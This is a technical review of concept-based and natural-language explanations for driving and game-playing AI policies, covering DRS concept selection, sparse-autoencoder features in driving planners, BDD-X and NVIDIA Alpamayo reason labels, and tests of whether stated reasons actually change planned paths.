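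*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) illustrates the problem with four states, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a ring. At each step the agent can stay or move to either neighbour. A step earns 1 point if it starts in state 1 or 3, and nothing if it starts in state 2 or 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in state 1 or 3 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From state 2 or 4, the best choice is to move, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

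Suppose the policy sees only a single yes-or-no concept. If the concept is "the number is even", the policy can take the best action in every state by moving when the answer is yes and staying when it is no. If the concept is "the number is a multiple of 3", the policy can't tell states 1, 2 and 4 apart, although it should stay in state 1 and move in the other two. The best single rule for those three states is to keep moving in the same direction, for example to the right.

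| Starting state | "Even" | "Multiple of 3" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

The second concept is correct in every state, but the agent still leaves state 1 when it should stay. One wrong move does little harm here, but the same kind of problem could lead the car at the junction, whose only concept was "pedestrian ahead", to drive through a red light.

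### The argument over hand-picked features

Lin and colleagues argue in their paper on embedded self-prediction that hand-picked features are worth the effort of obtaining them in many applications that need informative explanations. Without such features, explanations must rely on something like saliency maps, which each viewer interprets subjectively. They add that suitable features often exist already, and that experts and engineers can supply others with reasonable effort.

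Lin and colleagues also offer a general recipe for choosing features. For example, a variable with a few meaningful ranges becomes a set of yes-or-no features, one for each range. The recipe still requires judgement. In Lunar Lander, they saw no intuitive way to divide the continuous variables like this, so they based their explanations mainly on how much each variable would change.

The defence is most convincing for games and simulators, where the software already keeps a list of variables, unlike a camera image. Raman and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a slow loop in which practitioners pick some concepts, train a policy, evaluate it and revise the list. This takes expertise and guarantees nothing about the result. Trying every option is infeasible, since there are about 7.7 billion ways to choose 11 concepts from the 44 candidates in one of their smaller tests.

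Hand-picked lists also miss things, such as the burning vehicle in Waymo's example, and they rarely transfer to other environments. Whether a cart has left its track is a useful feature in Cart Pole but meaningless in Tug of War. Raman and colleagues needed a separate list of candidates for each of their five test environments.

Using a list of concepts also requires labels, because a network needs examples with correct concept values to learn from. LICORICE, a method by Ye, Milani and colleagues, trains concept-based agents when labels are scarce. Reducing the need for labels makes a list less expensive to use, but it doesn't add concepts missing from the list.

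### Selecting concepts by their effect on decisions

Raman and colleagues call a concept decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), measures how much a confusion matters by the distance between two states:

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, taking the largest difference over all actions a

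In the ring, staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in state 2, while moving is worth 9.1 in state 1 and 9 in state 2. The distance between the two states is the larger difference, 1.9. States 1 and 3 have a distance of 0, so confusing them does no harm.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary policy without concepts and estimate its action values.
2. Let this policy act, and record the value of every candidate concept in the states it visits.
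3. Calculate the distance between each pair of recorded states.
4. Choose k concepts so that the distances between the pairs they fail to separate add up to as little as possible. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the policy acts differently, or a lower share if that is impossible.
5. Train a new policy that receives only the chosen concepts.

In the ring, the only states that "even" fails to distinguish are a distance of 0 apart. "Multiple of 3" fails to distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 4, for a total distance of 3.8, so DRS picks "even".

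No known method solves step 4 quickly in every case, but the researchers' solver took less than ten minutes in each of their environments. The problem is easier because an agent encounters few of the possible combinations of concept values. In Pong, which had 228 candidate concepts, 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951 different combinations.

### What the guarantee is worth

Let ε be the largest distance between any two states that the chosen concepts fail to separate, measured with the best policy's action values. Raman and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that the loss in value from any starting state is at most

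2ε / (1 − γ)²

If ε is 0, nothing is lost. Otherwise the limit can be too loose to be useful. For "multiple of 3", the limit is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, although no policy in the game can earn more than 10 and the actual loss is never more than 0.9.

A second theorem states that DRS finds the set with the smallest possible ε if it drops the 75% requirement and separates pairs strictly in order of distance, starting with the largest. The theorem doesn't cover the version tested in the experiments, which kept the requirement but not the strict order. The strict order had lowered performance in Cart Pole.

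### How well the selected concepts worked

The tests covered Cart Pole, Pong, Boxing, a MiniGrid puzzle in which the agent needs a key to open a door, and insulin dosing for diabetes. The insulin test used a simulator, although the paper calls it a real-world healthcare environment. In each test, DRS kept a quarter of the candidate concepts. The researchers compared its selection with a random one, with the concepts whose values varied most, and with the selection of a greedy method that looked for concepts explaining differences in action values.

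When the policies received the true concept values, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in Cart Pole, 44% in insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. In MiniGrid it consistently chose concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which the greedy and variation-based methods left out.

In a second set of tests, neural networks estimated the concepts from images. A variant called DRS-log accounts for the networks' errors. If a concept differs between two states and the network is right 95% of the time, its two estimates still differ with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. One or both versions of DRS ranked at or near the top in all four environments in these tests. However, the policies received unrounded concept scores, so leakage may have contributed to these results.

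Even well-chosen concepts were not enough when there were too few of them. With only two concepts, Cart Pole agents scored at most 38 out of 100. DRS also doesn't set the number of concepts, k, so a person still has to choose it.

Raman and colleagues report that DRS can reproduce a manual selection, but they tested this on bird classification, which involves no sequence of decisions. DRS picked the same 112 of 312 attributes that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. Picking the attributes that vary most produced the same 112, so the result is not evidence for decision-relevance in particular.

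The paper also claims benefits for human–AI collaboration, but the researchers tested this with a simulated helper, not people. The helper corrected a random half of the concepts while the agent was running. In most environments, the researchers first weakened the agents so there would be more to correct. After the corrections, DRS agents earned 87% more reward than the best alternative in MiniGrid, 40% more in Cart Pole, 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing, but they were already ahead before the corrections. In Cart Pole, the corrections raised the DRS agent's own reward by only 7%, so most of its lead probably came from the initial selection of concepts. The simulated helper was also always right, whereas the people in Bogani and colleagues' experiments left most of the wrong concepts unchanged.

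DRS can't add to the list of candidate concepts, so someone still has to supply it. In these tests, the candidates were mostly thresholds on variables that the researchers had picked, such as "ball velocity below −1", and the paper suggests that a language model could also write the list. To save computation, the algorithm treats states that agree on every candidate as a single state, so it will not report that the list lacks a concept.

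### A Go agent with 64 unnamed concepts

Other researchers start from what a trained network already distinguishes. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) does this with agents that play Go on a 7 × 7 board, mainly to transfer strategies from one agent to another. A trained network converts each board into 128 numbers. K-means, a standard clustering method, uses these numbers to sort the boards into 64 groups of similar boards, and a new policy learns to choose its move from the group number alone.

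The bottleneck is tight because each label is one of 64 and so carries at most six bits of information. Unlike a continuous score, a label can't carry extra information in its decimal places. The new policy for the strongest agent won 99.1% of its games against a standard Go program, about the same as the original agent.

To test whether the concepts affect play, Pravetz replaced the concept in each of 500 positions with five others in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 overrides. Since the policy has no other input, this figure mainly measures how often different concepts lead to different moves. In a second test, the agent played a random legal move whenever a particular concept came up. Without this interference, it won every game.

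| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| 47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| 29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

The win rate fell by less than five percentage points for each of the other 60 concepts. The most common concept therefore mattered far less than concept 16, and a display that ranked concepts by frequency would highlight the wrong one.

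These win rates are weak evidence that the concepts capture strategy, because the opponent is easy to exploit on such a small board. Another policy, which received the same concept in every position and so ignored the board, won 97.2% of its games. The test also does not show what concept 16 represents. It is a numbered group of boards, and Pravetz leaves verbal descriptions to future work. Repeating the clustering with a different random start produces noticeably different groups, so any names would apply to only one run.

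The same procedure failed in Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The original agent earned 15.1 points per life, and the version with 64 concepts earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the clustering grouped similar-looking frames even when the ball's motion required opposite moves. This is the same problem as in the ring, and it shows that concepts can be insufficient even when no person chose them. The original agent played well from the same internal features, so the clustering probably discarded the information about the ball.

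### Adding concepts until the bottleneck is good enough

In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) let the task determine how many concepts to keep. They begin with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reproduce another model's internal activity closely by combining only a few features at a time from a large learned set. The hope is that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, as single units in the original model often do not.

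AnyBottle treats these features as candidate concepts and uses an ordinary opaque classifier as a teacher. Each round does the following:

1. Predict the teacher's outputs as well as possible from the concepts selected so far, and calculate what remains unexplained, R.
2. Take the examples with the largest unexplained part, and find the regions that the teacher relies on and the current bottleneck ignores.
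3. Among the features active in those regions, add the one with the highest score ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖, where c is the feature's activity across all examples.
4. Retrain the bottleneck classifier. Stop when its accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or no longer improves.

In one image test, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved chainsaw recognition. After the last round, the classifier learns to work with any number of concepts, in the order the method found them, so it can stop early on easy images. It was more than 90% confident about a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

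The bottleneck reached the teacher's accuracy on most of six image datasets. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a simple classifier with access to all the SAE's active features. The exception was a dataset of skin lesion images, where it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy.

Stammer and colleagues point out that their method selects for agreement with the teacher, not correctness. If, hypothetically, the teacher recognised a disease by a ruler in the photograph, the bottleneck would learn to do the same. The method also can't select a feature that the SAE never learned. The researchers tested it only on image and text classification, so nobody yet knows whether a driving or game-playing policy could match its teacher with so few concepts.

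### Naming the features of a driving planner

Two 2026 papers applied SAEs to driving models that propose or list many paths and pick the one with the best score. In both, the researchers trained the SAE after the driving model was trained, using the internal activity from which the model scores paths.

Motzkus and Bernhard named features by finding the recorded scenes in which each was most active. They also grouped features that tended to be active together, and made heatmaps of the image regions that activated a feature. Some features responded to a car ahead, and one to yellow road markings at left turns. They warn that the heatmaps can mislead, for instance when a feature represents the weather or the overall layout of a scene. They consider giving every feature a clear meaning generally infeasible.

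The main intervention set three of the 256 features in one model, GTRS, to zero in every scene. This changed the chosen paths and raised the model's overall score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original model without an SAE. The car stayed on the road more often and had fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The researchers had picked one feature because it harmed several parts of the score, and the other two because they were influential and closely correlated with the first. The paper doesn't say what any of the three represents, so an engineer could use this correction to make the car more cautious but couldn't explain what the car had stopped reacting to.

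Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a planner that receives images from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction to go straight, left or right. They grouped features that were active in the same scenes, then named each of the four groups after the usual route instruction and speed in the 50 scenes where it was most active: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, slow left turns and slow right turns.

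The groups identified the route instruction correctly in 98.3% of scenes, which is less impressive because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs. When the researchers combined the same images with different instructions and motion histories, about 67% of the variation in the features came from the instruction and motion alone, and the rest depended at least partly on the image.

To connect features to things in the scene, Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians. In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to stopping, and a few features changed sharply. They then raised individual features directly and had the planner choose again. Raising feature 137 increased braking in every scene they tried.

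Changing features changed the path in both studies, but a feature's apparent meaning predicted the change only weakly. For example, if a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, raising it should make the car brake. The direction of the change matched this kind of expectation in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and the strengths of the two effects had a correlation of only 0.172. Some of the mismatch may come from flawed image edits. Both papers also relied on open-loop tests.

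### Domain knowledge before or after training

When people choose the concepts, they know what each name is supposed to mean before training starts and can check the model's estimates against the scene, but the list may leave out something the decision depends on. Discovered features can preserve more of what the model uses. When all of GTRS's scoring information passed through the SAE, its score fell only from 0.524 to 0.496, but this took 256 features, with up to 64 active for each path, which is too many for a passenger to read even if they all had names.

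Naming the concepts takes the same expertise as writing a list of them. Only someone who knows Go could say what the boards in concept 16 have in common. A name can also describe the scenes correctly without fully explaining how the concept affects the decision. Motzkus and Bernhard found that a "car ahead" feature influenced the model's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often stop close together at lights. Someone who read "car ahead" on a display would think of the risk of a collision, while the model was partly using the feature as a sign of a red light.

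Stammer and colleagues propose that an automated system suggest names for features and test them on edited images, for example to see whether a feature responds to colour or shape. They still want a person to check the result, which is realistic for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. Such a check could also reveal a concept missing from a hand-picked list, such as the colour of the traffic light at a junction. None of these papers tried this with a driving policy.

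## Driving and game-playing models that put reasons into words, 2018–2026

A model that generates explanations in sentences doesn't need a fixed list of concepts. Its explanations can include a school bus about to stop even if nobody listed school buses as a concept. But someone still has to supply its training sentences, and designers can connect words to a decision in as many ways as they can connect numbers to one.

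### Learning reasons from people who weren't driving

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built the BDD-X dataset from 6,984 dashboard-camera videos, about 77 hours of driving. They asked online workers who knew US traffic rules to imagine themselves as driving instructors. For each action, a worker marked when it began and ended, then described and justified it in separate boxes. In one pair, the car changes to the left lane (description) because a school bus ahead is stopping (justification). The dataset has over 26,000 such pairs and is still in use. *X-Blocks* (2026) analysed 16,392 of the dataset's explanations, which average 13.8 words.

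The workers saw only the videos, so they had to infer the driver's reasons. Kim and colleagues call a justification given after the fact a rationalization. They call an explanation introspective if it is based on the system's internal state and represents how its input causes its behaviour. They acknowledge that nobody can write down a neural controller's true reasons, so even a model designed to give introspective explanations has to learn from rationalizations.

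### Tying the text to the controller's attention

Their controller divides the view into 240 regions. It gives each region i a list of features xᵢ and an attention weight αᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The rest of the controller receives the weighted sum

y = Σ αᵢxᵢ

and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. A region with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to y, though it can still influence how the network distributes the weights. A highly weighted region may also have no effect on the driving. Kim and Canny had earlier removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels by checking which ones mattered, but the 2018 model doesn't include this check.

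After training the controller, the researchers froze it and trained a text generator, which receives the predicted acceleration and change of course along with image features. They compared three versions. With strong alignment, the generator reuses the controller's weighted features. With weak alignment, it computes its own weights βᵢ and pays a penalty proportional to

Σ αᵢ(log αᵢ − log βᵢ)

In the rationalization version, the generator computes its own weights without a penalty. To see how the penalty works when it is used, suppose the controller puts 0.9 of its weight on a traffic light and 0.1 on a parked car. If the generator uses the same weights, the penalty is 0. If it weights the two equally, the penalty is about 0.37, so training pushes its weights back towards the light.

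In one example, the controller attended to a vehicle in front. The aligned versions generated text saying that the car ahead was moving slowly, while the rationalization version generated text saying that the car was turning right. The controller doesn't receive the text in any version. Alignment makes the generator attend to the same regions as the controller, but the generator still learns what to write about those regions from the workers.

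The researchers scored the text with CIDEr-D, which measures how closely its wording matches a worker's, and with human judges. Three judges rated the text for each of 250 video intervals, and a text counted as correct if at least two of them rated it correct.

| Version | CIDEr-D, explanations | Explanations judged correct | Descriptions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 62.0 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
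| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

Describing an action was much easier than explaining it. Weak alignment produced only five more correct explanations out of 250 than rationalization, whose generator has no tie to the controller's attention, and the researchers report no significance test. The judges rated whether a reason was right for the video, but they couldn't tell what the controller had responded to.

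### Rules that guide a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, words can influence a policy while it is still being formed. Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, repeat three steps:

1. The agent acts and records its episodes.
2. A language model receives the episodes with the highest and lowest rewards and writes a rule that should lead to high rewards.
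3. The agent continues learning with the rule as a guide.

One task is a maze in which some cells are coloured. Red means that the best move is south, and blue means north and then east. The agent learns by Q-learning, and the rule changes which next action each update assumes:

a′ = argmax [Q(s′, a) + λ log p(a | s′, rule)]

Here p is the probability that the language model assigns to an action given the rule, and λ sets the rule's influence. In an invented example with λ = 0.1, the agent is in a red cell and values south at 0.50 and east at 0.55. The language model gives south a probability of 0.8 and east 0.1. South then scores 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 and east 0.55 − 0.23 = 0.32, so the update assumes south. If experience later raises the value of east to 0.80, east scores 0.57 and the update assumes east despite the rule.

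The trained maze agent takes the action with the highest value in its table, so the method, despite its name, is not a bottleneck in the sense used for concept models. When the researchers let the language model choose the moves from the final rules alone, it solved no mazes within the time limit. They consider it an advantage that the policy can contain skills that no sentence captures. The rule "go south on red" therefore explains only part of the policy and does not cover uncoloured cells.

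The rules helped the agent learn. It was no faster than ordinary Q-learning on a single maze, but it adapted faster to a new maze with the same colour code. The ordinary agent couldn't see colours, so it had little to transfer. An agent that could see them improved faster at first but took longer to finish learning. Every final rule included the meaning of red, and 60% included the meaning of blue. When the researchers scrambled the rewards before asking for a rule, the agent learned more slowly, so the content of the rules mattered.

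Four other tasks tested the same idea:

- In a communication game, agents without rules settled on arbitrary codes, while agents with rules settled on the one people prefer, in which "1" means ball 1.
- A robot arm had to lift a heavy paper bag. A vision-language model suggested the handles, but rules drawn from good and bad attempts led the robot to less obvious places such as the bottom, and it earned higher rewards.
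- In two image tasks, a language model described a picture for another model to recreate. The rule went into its prompt, so here the words were a direct input to the policy.

Three studies with people followed. Fifty students solved a maze, and those who had read a rule took fewer steps than those who got no help or saw a picture of the best moves in a similar maze. Twenty online workers rebuilt pictures faster and more accurately from descriptions written under a rule. Twelve others described birds, and the rules significantly improved the recreated images for species and colour. These results show that people can use what the agent learned. Unlike Madumal and colleagues' participants, nobody had to predict the agent's next action, so the studies don't measure how well people understood the agent.

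### From answering questions to reasoning before the path

Driving researchers first expanded the text from a single justification to questions and answers. DriveLM links questions about what is on the road, what it will do next and what the car should do, so that earlier answers can inform later ones. People labelled its real scenes, and rules generated the labels for its simulated ones. However, an answer about the scene isn't necessarily a reason for the manoeuvre. Manalu and colleagues found that most samples in the dataset lacked a single removable object that a driving model would name as relevant to its manoeuvre.

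Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, took its early training text from drivers who described what they were doing as they drove, so the reasons came from the person who made the decision, unlike those in BDD-X. The resulting model, LINGO-1 (2023), commented on driving and answered questions but did not drive. LINGO-2 (2024) used one language model to produce both commentary and a path. Sharing a model lets the commentary and the path influence each other but doesn't guarantee that they do.

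More recent models write their reasoning first and then plan. AutoVLA generates words and then action tokens in a single sequence, and each action token stands for a short, physically possible movement. Every token depends on all the earlier ones, so the reasoning can affect the path, as can the camera images and the car's recent motion.

ORION instead passes its planning token to a generative planner, which can produce several plausible paths. The text can affect the path only through this token, which also carries information from the images.

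SimLingo, which Renz and colleagues built for the CARLA simulator, can use the images, the route and any preceding text when it plans. Its training also pairs the same scene with different instructions, such as to speed up or change lanes, each with a matching path. The image alone doesn't determine the right path, so the model has to learn to follow the instruction it is given. This doesn't show that the model also relies on reasons it writes itself, which may only repeat what the image already shows.

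### A sentence and a path generator

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes a short "chain of causation", such as a statement that the car is stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. A separate path generator then plans about six seconds of driving. The main paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), lists the inputs in order as images, the car's past motion, the reason and the path.

The language model and the path generator are connected by the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results. As the language model processes each piece of an image, each past position and each word, it saves numbers that later steps can look up. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the path generator can read the full cache at every layer. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, checked the released code and found no separate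 interface between reasoning and planning. The path generator can therefore use the sentence, or use the image entries without it.

It builds the path by a method called flow matching. In training, it sees a mixture of random noise ε and the correct sequence of accelerations and curvatures a:

aₜ = ta + (1 − t)ε

and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the correct values. When driving, it starts from noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction. Suppose one acceleration should be 2 and its random starting value is −1. If every prediction is correct, the direction is 3, and ten steps of 0.1 × 3 bring the value to 2. At each step the network consults the cache again, so the words have repeated opportunities to influence the result, as do the images.

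According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture, with additional reinforcement learning to align the text and the path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) dates the model's release to March 2026, and the company's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* says it also accepts navigation guidance. In the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA says, a path generator with 2 billion parameters still works from the internal representation of a separate reasoning model with 32 billion.

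| Model | Can the words affect the path? | What else reaches the path? | Source of the reason labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Yes, as earlier tokens | Images and recent motion | A larger vision-language model, told what the driver did |
| ORION | Only through the planning token | Scene information in the same token | Questions and answers generated by a vision-language model |
| SimLingo | Yes, as earlier tokens | Images and route | Templates filled in from the simulator |
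| Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5 | Yes, through the cache | Images and past motion in the same cache | People and vision-language models |

### How NVIDIA made its reason labels

The NVIDIA researchers found three common faults in earlier driving explanations. Some gave vague advice, such as to be cautious, some cited irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather, and some cited events that hadn't happened by the time of the decision. The last fault arises when annotators watch the whole video before explaining a decision in the middle of it.

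Their own procedure starts from a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. An annotator lists possible causes from the preceding two seconds before watching the next six. The annotator then picks the car's decision from a list of 15, such as yielding or changing lanes, and writes a sentence linking it to the causes. Unlike the 21 reasons in BDD-OIA, the causes are open-ended. Annotators should favour the immediate cause, such as the vehicle ahead when the car stops behind it at a red light.

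People provide or verify roughly a tenth of the labels, and vision-language models such as GPT-5 write the rest. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000 by answering true-or-false questions about each label's decision and causes. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 agreed with human judgements in 92% of cases, which makes its grading more credible, although the same kind of model wrote many of the labels. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* reports that Nvidia has released its automatic labelling pipeline, so outsiders can now examine the process.

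The procedure removes obvious errors, but the annotator is still explaining someone else's driving, as in BDD-X. The human driver at the red light might have been watching the light rather than the stopped vehicle. Alpamayo would still learn to write about the vehicle, whether its own path depended on the vehicle or the light.

### What reasons did for driving

To measure the effect of reasons, the NVIDIA researchers trained otherwise similar models on the same driving clips. One learned only the path. Another also learned to write simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and a third learned to write full reasons. Each model proposed six paths. For the one closest to the human driver's path, the table gives the average displacement error over six seconds.

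| Training | Ordinary scenes, no route | Ordinary scenes, route given | Difficult scenes, route given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.971 m | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Actions and path | 0.988 m | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Reasons and path | 0.955 m | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

These models have half a billion parameters. Adding reasons reduced the error most in difficult scenes, by nearly 13%. Writing only actions, without causes, achieved about half of that reduction. In ordinary scenes, giving the path-only model the route reduced the error by 14%, while adding reasons reduced it by 2% without the route and 5% with it. Because only the best of six paths was scored, the results also don't show whether the car would have chosen that path.

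The researchers then ran the models in a closed loop in 75 difficult simulated scenarios, where other road users repeated their recorded movements. The model with reasons left the road in 11% of scenarios, compared with 17% for the path-only model. The paper also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but this is a fall from 4% to 3%, or less than one scenario out of 75. The reported error ranges of ±3 and ±2 points overlap. The distance between events, excluding close encounters from behind, hardly changed, at 0.87 km compared with 0.86 km.

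Better driving after training on reasons does not show that the written reasons affect the planned path. Learning to write "pedestrian in the crosswalk" may improve the network's recognition of pedestrians, and the path generator can get that information from the image entries in the cache. Writing also gives the network more computation before it plans, which might help regardless of what it writes. NVIDIA's comparison can't separate these explanations because it changes both the training and the presence of text.

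Manalu and colleagues describe less encouraging results from Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning. The models could still plan well without the reasoning, and even without images, but they planned worse without the background information supplied as text. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that the reasoning may be a by-product of planning.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a driving score of 77.74 and a route success rate of 54.62% for ORION on Bench2Drive. Without a matching version of ORION that writes no text, these figures can't show what the text contributed. Tang and colleagues also warn that text may look like reasoning when a separate planner has produced the action.

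### Rewarding the text for matching the path

When trained only by imitation, *Alpamayo-R1* often produced text that conflicted with its planned path. In one case, the text described the car stopping and then accelerating, but in the planned path the car stopped halfway and never resumed. The researchers added reinforcement learning with up to three kinds of reward. For the first, another model grades the written reason from 0 to 5 against the label. For the second, a program converts the path into simple actions and gives 1 if they fully match the behaviour described in the text and 0 otherwise. The third rewards safe paths.

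| Training | Path error | Grade for reasons | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasons and matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the reasons received much higher grades but matched the path less often, so the grades alone were misleading. Adding a reward for matching the path corrected the mismatch and reduced the path error. Close encounters fell most when the researchers added the safety reward.

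Even a perfect match would be limited evidence, because the program compares only the behaviour. "Stopping for a pedestrian" and "stopping for a red light" both match a path that stops. The network can also earn the reward by learning to describe a path it would have planned anyway.

These results come from an experimental model with half a billion parameters. Manalu and colleagues say that the R1 model they tested was not trained with reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo 1.5 was. *CausalDriveBench* links this later training to a 33.7-point drop in Alpamayo 1.5's percentage score on questions about causes. OpenREAD, whose rewards include correct answers to driving questions, dropped 2.3 points. The researchers suspect that the reward for matching text and path caused Alpamayo 1.5's drop, but they did not retrain either model with different rewards to test this.

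### The time it takes to write a reason

On a powerful NVIDIA graphics card, *Alpamayo-R1* took 99 milliseconds to produce a reason and a path, compared with 29 for the path-only model. Writing the reason, which was 40 tokens long, took the extra 70 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in that time. Generating the path took less than 9 milliseconds, whereas writing it out token by token would have taken 222.

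The delay grows when the model proposes several paths, because by default it writes a separate reason for each. Jeon and colleagues had the model write one reason for all the paths and made the path generator's software more efficient. Together these changes cut the delay by up to 69%, and the paths remained about as varied as before. This suggests that differences between the written reasons contributed little to the variety of paths, though the reasons for a single scene may already have been similar.

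Some developers replace written reasoning with internal vectors, which passengers can't read. Tang and colleagues cite OneVL, which scored 88.84 on NAVSIM in 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 in 6.58 seconds for a version with written reasoning. AutoVLA can instead skip the reasoning when it classifies a scene as simple, which saves time but leaves no explanation if the classification is wrong.

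## Tests of whether the stated reason moves the car, 2025–2026

In AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models, the written reason, the images and the car's recent motion can all affect the path. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how much the written reason affects it. One group trained models with and without reasoning. Others took already trained models, changed the text, the images or the recorded motion, and measured how the path changed.

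### Training without reasons or images

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on about 50,000 moments of real driving from nuPlan. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example, using the correct positions of objects, the state of the traffic lights and the path the human driver went on to take. Each example kept the images separate from the background text, which gave the car's current motion, recent path and route, so the researchers could leave out one kind of information and train an otherwise similar model on the rest.

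Each model was tested on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. In the closed-loop test, other road users didn't react to the car. The table gives planning scores out of 100 and collision rates over three seconds.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
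| No images, no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| With reasoning, no recent path | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| With reasoning, no background text | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

A model that couldn't see the road and gave no reasons scored as well as the full model, while a model without the background text scored much lower. Song and colleagues found the same pattern with a second language model. They propose that planning uses the background text as a shortcut and that the reasoning is a by-product.

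The result also exposes a weakness in the test. As in other driving benchmarks, the car's speed and recent path are enough to predict most of what it will do in the next few seconds. If a model can get a top score without images, the test can't show whether reasoning about them is useful.

Training comparisons have a second limit, because each row of the table is a different network. Even if two networks score equally, the one with reasoning may be using its text, while the one without may have learned to get the same result from the car's speed.

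Song and colleagues compared separately trained models, which is how Manalu and colleagues describe the study, but they also intervened on a single model. They replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible decision from another scene, then let it plan. Its closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. This is more direct evidence that the model made little use of its stated decision, although a planning score only coarsely measures how far a path has moved.

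The background text had a much larger effect. In a version with additional reinforcement learning, the researchers added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. They also mirrored the car's recent path, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre changed sides, but in every output they inspected, the text still justified the original direction.

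### Editing the model's own reasons

Manalu and colleagues tested four finished models, AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, without retraining them. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, and changed each model's reasoning in five ways:

- deleting it;
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length;
- swapping in the decision from another scene;
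- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right";
- negating the decision with a fixed template.

The table shows the average distance in metres that each edit moved the path, minus the distance that a paraphrase moved it. A negative value means that the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did. The last column gives the effect of blanking the cameras.

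| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
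| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

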